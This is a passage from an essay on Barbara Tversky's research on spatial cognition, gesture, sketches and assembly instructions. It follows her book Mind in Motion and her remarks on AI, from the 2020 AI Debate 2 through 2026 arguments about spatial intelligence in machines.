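The work on assembly followed the same course. Participants put together a television stand using only the photograph on the box, and then wrote instructions for somebody else. A second group rated the instructions, and a third tried to use them. The better instructions showed one significant step at a time, used arrows and guide lines to show how a part goes on, and showed the object from an angle that made the new part visible.

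Agrawala, Tversky and colleagues (2003) turned these preferences into a program in *Designing effective step-by-step assembly instructions*. A user gives it a three-dimensional model of the parts and their orientations, and can add rules about which parts belong together or go on first. The program must find an order of assembly that is physically possible and easy to draw. Earlier systems handled planning and drawing separately, but this program considers them together because an order that works mechanically may hide each new part behind the last one.

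In a follow-up, Heiser and colleagues (2004) compared the program's instructions with the manufacturer's and with highly rated ones made by hand. The program's instructions cut assembly time by an average of 35% and errors by 50%. The test used furniture, as the original experiments had, so it is weaker evidence that the same rules work for an engine.

At Columbia, Tversky took up similar problems with the computer scientist Steven Feiner, whose laboratory works on augmented reality. Someone repairing a machine often has to hold a part at a particular angle, and a headset can show that angle by drawing over the part. This is difficult with a small single-eye display such as Google Glass, which sits to one side of the wearer's view. *Interactive Visualizations for Monoscopic Eyewear to Assist in Manually Orienting Objects* (Tversky, Elvezio and colleagues, 2016) presented four ways to guide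 the rotation without an overlay.

Later papers with Feiner and Jen-Shuo Liu examined how many upcoming steps a display should show its wearer. In a virtual-reality task from 2021, people moved along a path from target to target. When lines marked the path, they did best with two or three upcoming steps in view and got worse with four. Without lines, they did best with one. A 2022 study used a harder task in augmented reality, in which people picked up objects, carried them and turned them to a given angle. They did best when they could see the movements for two steps but the rotation for only one. People can evidently plan a path further ahead than a rotation, and a display that shows more than they can take in slows them down, as the apprehension principle predicts.

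### What architects see in their own sketches

Unlike an instruction diagram, which should have one meaning, a designer's early sketch is useful partly because it has several. In *What architects and students perceive in their sketches*, Suwa and Tversky (1997) asked two practicing architects and seven architecture students to design an art museum, and filmed them as they drew. The participants then watched the footage and reported what they had been thinking at each point.

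Both groups noticed shapes and spatial relations in their sketches that they had not planned. The architects were better than the students at seeing how the building would work, such as how visitors would move through it, and they pursued a new idea further before moving on. They had learned to infer function from form, much as people do when they recognize the parts of a tool. The study included only two architects, and people who explain their thoughts afterward may make them sound more orderly than they were, so the study is better evidence of what designers can find in a sketch than of how experts in general differ from students.

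The two later worked with John Gero and Terry Purcell to study how people find new interpretations of ambiguous drawings, and reported that regrouping the parts helps.

Sketches can also limit designers. Students who drew information systems needed to show only which components were connected, yet they often put a truck at the bottom of the page and a satellite at the top, as if drawing a landscape. Tversky suggested that this layout makes the parts easier to recognize but may keep designers from noticing a more useful arrangement.

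### Why gesture helps

Most research on gesture concerns people who are talking to someone. Tversky and her students wanted to know whether gesture helps the person who makes it, so they studied people who were alone. In *Gestures for thinking* (2013), Jamalian, Giardino and Tversky had people sit by themselves and study written descriptions of environments. Most of them gestured without being asked, tracing paths and marking landmarks as though making a map in the air. When they had to sit on their hands, they remembered the environments less well. People also gestured when they were alone and studying descriptions of machines.

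Watching somebody else's gestures can also help. Kang and Tversky (2016), in *From hands to minds*, showed students a video on how a four-stroke engine works. Everyone heard the same explanation, but some saw the speaker gesture the shapes and positions of the parts, while others saw gestures showing what the parts do. Those who saw the action gestures included more of the engine's action in the diagrams they drew afterward and in their own explanations. Tversky had already found that people grasp a system's layout from a diagram fairly easily but have more trouble with how it works, which is what the action gestures showed. On her account, this is another example of the congruence principle, since a moving hand resembles a moving piston and the word "piston" does not.

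Other psychologists have explained the benefit differently, proposing that gesture helps speakers find words. Rauscher, Krauss and Chen (1996), in *Gesture, speech, and lexical access*, had people describe cartoons and found that they spoke less fluently about spatial matters when they couldn't gesture. But Kısa, Goldin-Meadow and Casasanto (2022), in *Do gestures really facilitate speech production?*, analyzed nearly 8,000 spoken phrases and found no difference in fluency between people who could gesture and people who couldn't. They also reviewed five decades of earlier studies and concluded that there is no reliable evidence that preventing gesture impairs speech.

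Another proposal is that gesture frees up memory. In *Explaining math*, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2001) gave children and adults a list to remember while explaining how they had solved a problem, and both groups remembered more of the list when they gestured. Cook, Yip and Goldin-Meadow (2012) found that meaningless hand movements did not have this effect. This result brings the memory account close to Tversky's. If a gesture saves effort only when it fits the thought, it probably does so by holding part of the thought, as a sketch would. The two accounts are hard to test separately in people who study alone, because someone who traces a route in the air has both a lighter memory load and a rough map.

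In a 2025 interview with the Institute of Art and Ideas, *Your body thinks as much as your mind*, Tversky said that people who sit on their hands have more trouble finding the words to explain how to get from their house to the train. Kısa and her colleagues failed to find this kind of effect. Tversky inferred that gesture helps thinking as well as speech, because gestures come before the words. The experiments with silent readers support her view better, since those readers did not have to find words. She called it "a bit of a mystery" why movements of the body should be so central to thought.

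She also conceded that "we can think without the body." People without arms, and people with no feeling below the neck, can think and explain things, just as blind people can find their way. As further evidence for the body's role, she said that people deprived of sensation lose control of their thoughts and their minds wander. But sensory deprivation removes sights and sounds as well as the feel of movement, so it can't show that movement keeps thoughts under control.

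## Mind in Motion and her remarks on AI, 2019 to 2026

For most of her career Tversky wrote for other researchers. *Mind in Motion* (2019) presented five decades of experiments to general readers in support of one claim, that spatial thinking is the foundation of abstract thought. This is the sixth of the book's nine "laws of cognition". The first, as Big Think notes in introducing an interview with her, is that there are no benefits without costs. For example, people simplify a crowded world into lines, boxes and grids, which makes it manageable but leads to errors such as the straightened maps she reported in 1981.

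### The argument of the book

Tversky begins with evolution, in which living things moved long before any of them spoke. She told IAI that even one-celled creatures approached what was nutritious and avoided what was harmful. In the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 19*, she called approaching and avoiding the basic motions. An animal that couldn't make them would not find food or shelter, or escape danger.

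She then turns to the brain, estimating that spatial thinking takes up half the cortex, its outer layer. She also discusses the hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex, where some cells fire when an animal is in a particular place and others fire at regular intervals as it moves about. These regions are also active when people think about events, other people and ideas. Tversky infers that abstract thought reuses the machinery animals already had for finding their way, rather than evolving its own.

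She also finds traces of this reuse in how people talk and gesture. People speak of grasping ideas, raising them, putting them together and tearing them apart. "There almost isn't any other way of talking about ideas," she said on a podcast from the software consultancy Thoughtworks. People also make shortened versions of these actions with empty hands. Almost anyone can understand a hand that goes up for rising inflation, she said, while the word for "rising" differs between languages.

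Tversky distinguishes "spatial" from "visual". People can learn what is above, below, inside or at the edge of something by touch and movement, and she pointed out that blind people can understand diagrams and do advanced mathematics. She kept the term "embodied cognition" out of the book because researchers mean different things by it, though she later thought this might have been a mistake. She uses the term partly to mean using the body to think.

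None of this yet shows that abstract thought depends on spatial thought. Movement came before language, but so did digestion, which nobody considers the basis of abstract thought. A metaphor can also outlast the thinking that produced it. People who say they "understand" a proof don't imagine standing under anything, and those who say they "grasp" one may not be imagining their hands. One brain region can also serve two kinds of thinking without either depending on the other. The hippocampus might record relations of every sort, with spatial relations as only one kind, in which case neither spatial nor abstract thought would be the foundation of the other.

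This worry has an older philosophical version. "Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction", in *The Philosopher*, describes the tradition of Plato and Descartes that theories of embodiment reject. In that tradition, abstract thought leaves behind the concrete features of the thinker's situation, including the practical problems of having a body. If that is right, the body should matter less as thinking becomes more abstract.

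Tversky's best reply comes from experiments in which changing something spatial changed what people thought, whereas a metaphor only accompanies a thought. Readers saw a trend in a line graph, for example, and a comparison in a bar graph. The experiments in which people sat on their hands are less useful here because they tested memory for environments, which are already spatial. They can't show that people need space to think about justice or debt.

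The graph experiments show that spatial form guides abstract thought, but not that abstract thought would fail without it. One of Tversky's own examples also suggests a limit to her thesis. She told Thoughtworks that people are more sensitive to differences between small amounts than between large ones, for light and sound as well as for quantity. The step from one to two therefore feels bigger than the step from 81 to 82, though in exact numbers the two are equal. She called the exact number system an extremely important cultural artifact because it lets people measure "beyond our own bodies". Here a system of symbols corrects what the older senses get wrong. This fits a moderate reading of her thesis, in which spatial thinking gets abstract thought started and continues to help it, but fits poorly with the idea that abstract thought can never become independent of space.

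### Marcus's four steps and AI Debate 2

While Tversky was presenting this argument to general readers, AI researchers were debating how far deep learning could go. In deep learning, a network of simple units, loosely modeled on neurons, learns from very large numbers of examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, was one of its best-known critics. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) objected that the field had mostly pursued general-purpose learning with ever-larger training sets and more computing power. He proposed four steps toward robust AI, his term for AI that works reliably and applies what it knows to new situations.

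The first step is a hybrid architecture, which combines networks that learn from examples with software that follows explicit rules. Such a system would then need general knowledge, for example that a cup holds liquid only while it is upright, and a way to reason from that knowledge to new conclusions. The last step is to build in cognitive models, which are continually updated records of who and what is in a situation and how they are related. These models are closely related to Tversky's spatial mental models but cover much more than space.

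In December 2019, Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a leading proponent of deep learning, in Montreal. On December 23, 2020, he and Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI brought together sixteen speakers online for a sequel, which Marcus moderated. Marcus said that 3,500 people had registered in advance, according to the Dukakis Institute's *AI Debate 2*. The European Commission's *Moving AI Forward* (2020), which announced the event, introduced Tversky as an authority on "visual-spatial reasoning and collaborative cognition".

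A viewer who blogs as gigasquid described the event, in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, as a showcase of three-minute presentations followed by discussion, so it was hardly a debate. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, later posted what he would have said if given six minutes.

Tversky spoke on the panel about neuroscience and psychology, with Kahneman and the neuroscientists Christof Koch, Adam Marblestone and Doris Tsao. *AI Debate 2* (2020), the event's web page, titles her statement "Thinking with the Body and the World" and links to a video of it. The reports in VentureBeat and Synced omit her remarks, and Synced covers the whole panel in one sentence. In *AI Debate 2*, a reading list for the audience, Boucher (2020) recommends *Mind in Motion* under Tversky's name and *The Next Decade in AI* under Marcus's. Marcus proposed the four steps, and nothing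 in the program attributes them to Tversky.

At the end, Marcus asked all the speakers where they wanted AI to go. Gigasquid paraphrased some of the answers, such as the hope that AI will help people notice their own biases, but did not record who gave each one.

Koch, then president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, called his statement "Don't look (anymore) at neuroscience for help with AI". His reasons that evening are no better documented than Tversky's remarks. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), he described the brain as "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe", which would be one reason not to copy it. The two titles are compatible, because Koch was warning AI researchers away from the study of the brain, while Tversky's subject was what people do with their bodies and surroundings, which psychologists can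 study without recording from neurons.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, came closest to Tversky's subject. Li had created ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled pictures that researchers used to train and test programs for recognizing objects, but she had come to think that recognizing objects was no longer enough. She said that humans and animals become intelligent by actively perceiving the world and acting on it, whereas AI systems at the time learned from data that people had selected and labeled. She called for "embodied" agents that could explore, and described a "fundamentally critical loop between perception and actuation" that drives learning and reasoning.

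Li's title was "In search of the next AI North Star: a tale of two kittens". The kittens are probably those in a 1963 experiment by psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten walked around and pulled a second in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight normally. The experiment supports Tversky's view that action shapes perception, though it has no bearing on abstract thought.

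Kahneman made a related point when some researchers compared deep learning to System 1, his term for fast, automatic thinking. According to gigasquid, he replied that the human version contains much more than the AI version, including a model of the world.

### Later interviews

Tversky gave her most direct answer about AI in the undated unSILOed interview, when the host asked what her theory implies for the field. She said that many people in AI were trying to mimic the brain's mechanisms, which was hard because the brain has different kinds of neurons with specific connections, and many specializations that nobody fully understands. But she said many researchers were now realizing that they "need to think about how a body in the world is experiencing things".

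She was right about the difficulty. Quanta Magazine reports that a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. It is less clear that many AI researchers were trying to copy the brain. Some early ideas did come from neuroscience. Image-recognition networks use a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual system of cats. But backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with many layers, did not come directly from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine adds that most computer scientists don't have the brain foremost in mind. Her description better fits a smaller group of researchers, such as those in Srikanth Ramaswamy's laboratory at Newcastle University, who found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

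In her comment about bodies, she was also reporting what AI researchers were coming to think. She evidently welcomed this change in their thinking, but she did not argue that a machine must have a body to be intelligent.

The Thoughtworks conversation probably dates from 2022, since Tversky mentioned that Europe was going back on its climate goals to meet demand for fuel. She mentioned AI while explaining why people make snap judgments. She said that a baby first has to learn to tell objects from their backgrounds, and that computers can now do this too, but that getting them to do it took a long time and a lot of computing power. The remark makes human vision look impressive, but it also implies that programs without bodies acquired a skill that babies develop while looking, reaching and moving.

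Her hosts, Barton Friedland and Jarno Kartela, advised companies on decisions and were keener to discuss AI. Friedland described an "AI-augmented" approach in which they collect data on people's assumptions and build them into a simulation that everyone can adjust, to give people something to discuss. Tversky responded by praising a toy-like Danish tool that groups use to build three-dimensional networks of ideas by hand. She said she was "a bit of a fan of tangible stuff" and found using it much easier than working on a screen. Both the simulation and the Danish tool externalize a group's thinking, as a diagram does, and neither requires a machine that thinks as people do.

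In April 2022 she also gave an interview to Helen and Dave Edwards of the Artificiality Institute, which studies how people live and work with AI. The institute released it again on January 11, 2024, as models that handle pictures as well as text were spreading. The Artificiality Institute's *Best of* (2024) calls the parallels between her research and these multimodal models "striking" because both combine information from several senses. The comparison is the hosts' own, and it leaves out much of what Tversky cares about. She holds that people learn about space by moving and acting in it, and that people who cannot see can still think spatially very well. A model that receives pictures along with text gets another kind of data, but it still has not moved or acted in space.

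Tversky does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of AI, its regulation or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

### Human minds and machines in 2026

*Mind in Motion* is about how people think. Whether machines need spatial thinking is a separate question, because a machine may reach the same result another way, as programs did in separating objects from backgrounds. Li has argued both that spatial thinking underlies human thought and that machines need it. In *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025), she called large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "wordsmiths in the dark". In a passage reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Spatial Intelligence Is AI's Next Frontier*, she described spatial intelligence as the scaffolding of human cognition, at work in reasoning "even on the most abstract topics", which is very nearly Tversky's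 thesis. Li added that giving machines this ability will transform robotics, storytelling and much else.

Li now runs World Labs, a company that works on spatial intelligence, so she has a commercial interest in the second claim. Investors have taken that claim seriously. Fortune's *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes investors putting money into "world models", which learn how scenes look and change. One of the entrepreneurs, Louis Castricato, had studied language models for eight years and felt he was reaching a dead end. But Li's position is more moderate than the phrase "wordsmiths in the dark" suggests. According to People Managing People, she said at the HumanX conference that spatial intelligence is a different category of problem and doesn't replace language models.

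Models trained on words and pictures have gone further than many researchers expected. At the 2020 debate the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that making the tallest building taller would not get AI to common sense, and that "GPT-4, -5, or -6 may not cut it". In August 2026 Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, said on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she would never have dreamed how far training on huge amounts of human language and images could go. According to Zuckerman (2025), in *Govern or be governed*, Marcus was still arguing in October 2025 for his first step, a hybrid of language models and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

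The strongest challenge to the idea that machines need bodies for abstract thought is original work in geometry by a model that had never moved through space or handled an object. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

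This counts against the claim that a machine must have a body before it can reason about abstract things. It doesn't refute Tversky, who was describing people. It also leaves open whether the model used anything like a spatial representation, because mathematicians can often turn geometry into symbols. For example, Erdős's own best arrangement was a suitably scaled square grid, and counting the unit distances in it reduces to counting the ways to write a whole number as the sum of two squares.

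The models also learned from material made by people with bodies. Mitchell called it "human-generated language and images", and much of it is what Tversky calls externalized thought, including proofs, maps, diagrams, instructions and language full of words like "grasp" and "rise". People may have needed spatial thinking to produce this material even if a machine can learn from it without such thinking. The success of language models is therefore compatible with her account of where human abstraction came from. But their fluency with spatial words doesn't support her account, since they could have learned the words without whatever lies behind them in people.

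Li's case is strongest for spatial tasks, such as guiding a robot through an unfamiliar kitchen. Researchers have also asked how well language models do without that kind of training. AIhub's *AAAI2025 invited talk round-up 1* (2025) covers a talk at a major AI conference titled "Can Large Language Models Reason about Spatial Information?"

Correct answers alone would not show that a model thinks about space as people do. Tversky learned most from people's errors and delays, but a model's would need careful interpretation. A model that placed Rome south of Philadelphia might only be repeating a mistake from human writing, and one that answered correctly might have looked up the two latitudes. Similarly, a model could divide a written story into events where readers do by relying on paragraph breaks and words like "then", which writers use to mark divisions they have already made. A silent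 film of somebody making a bed would be a better test, because the model would have to find the boundaries between events in the movements.
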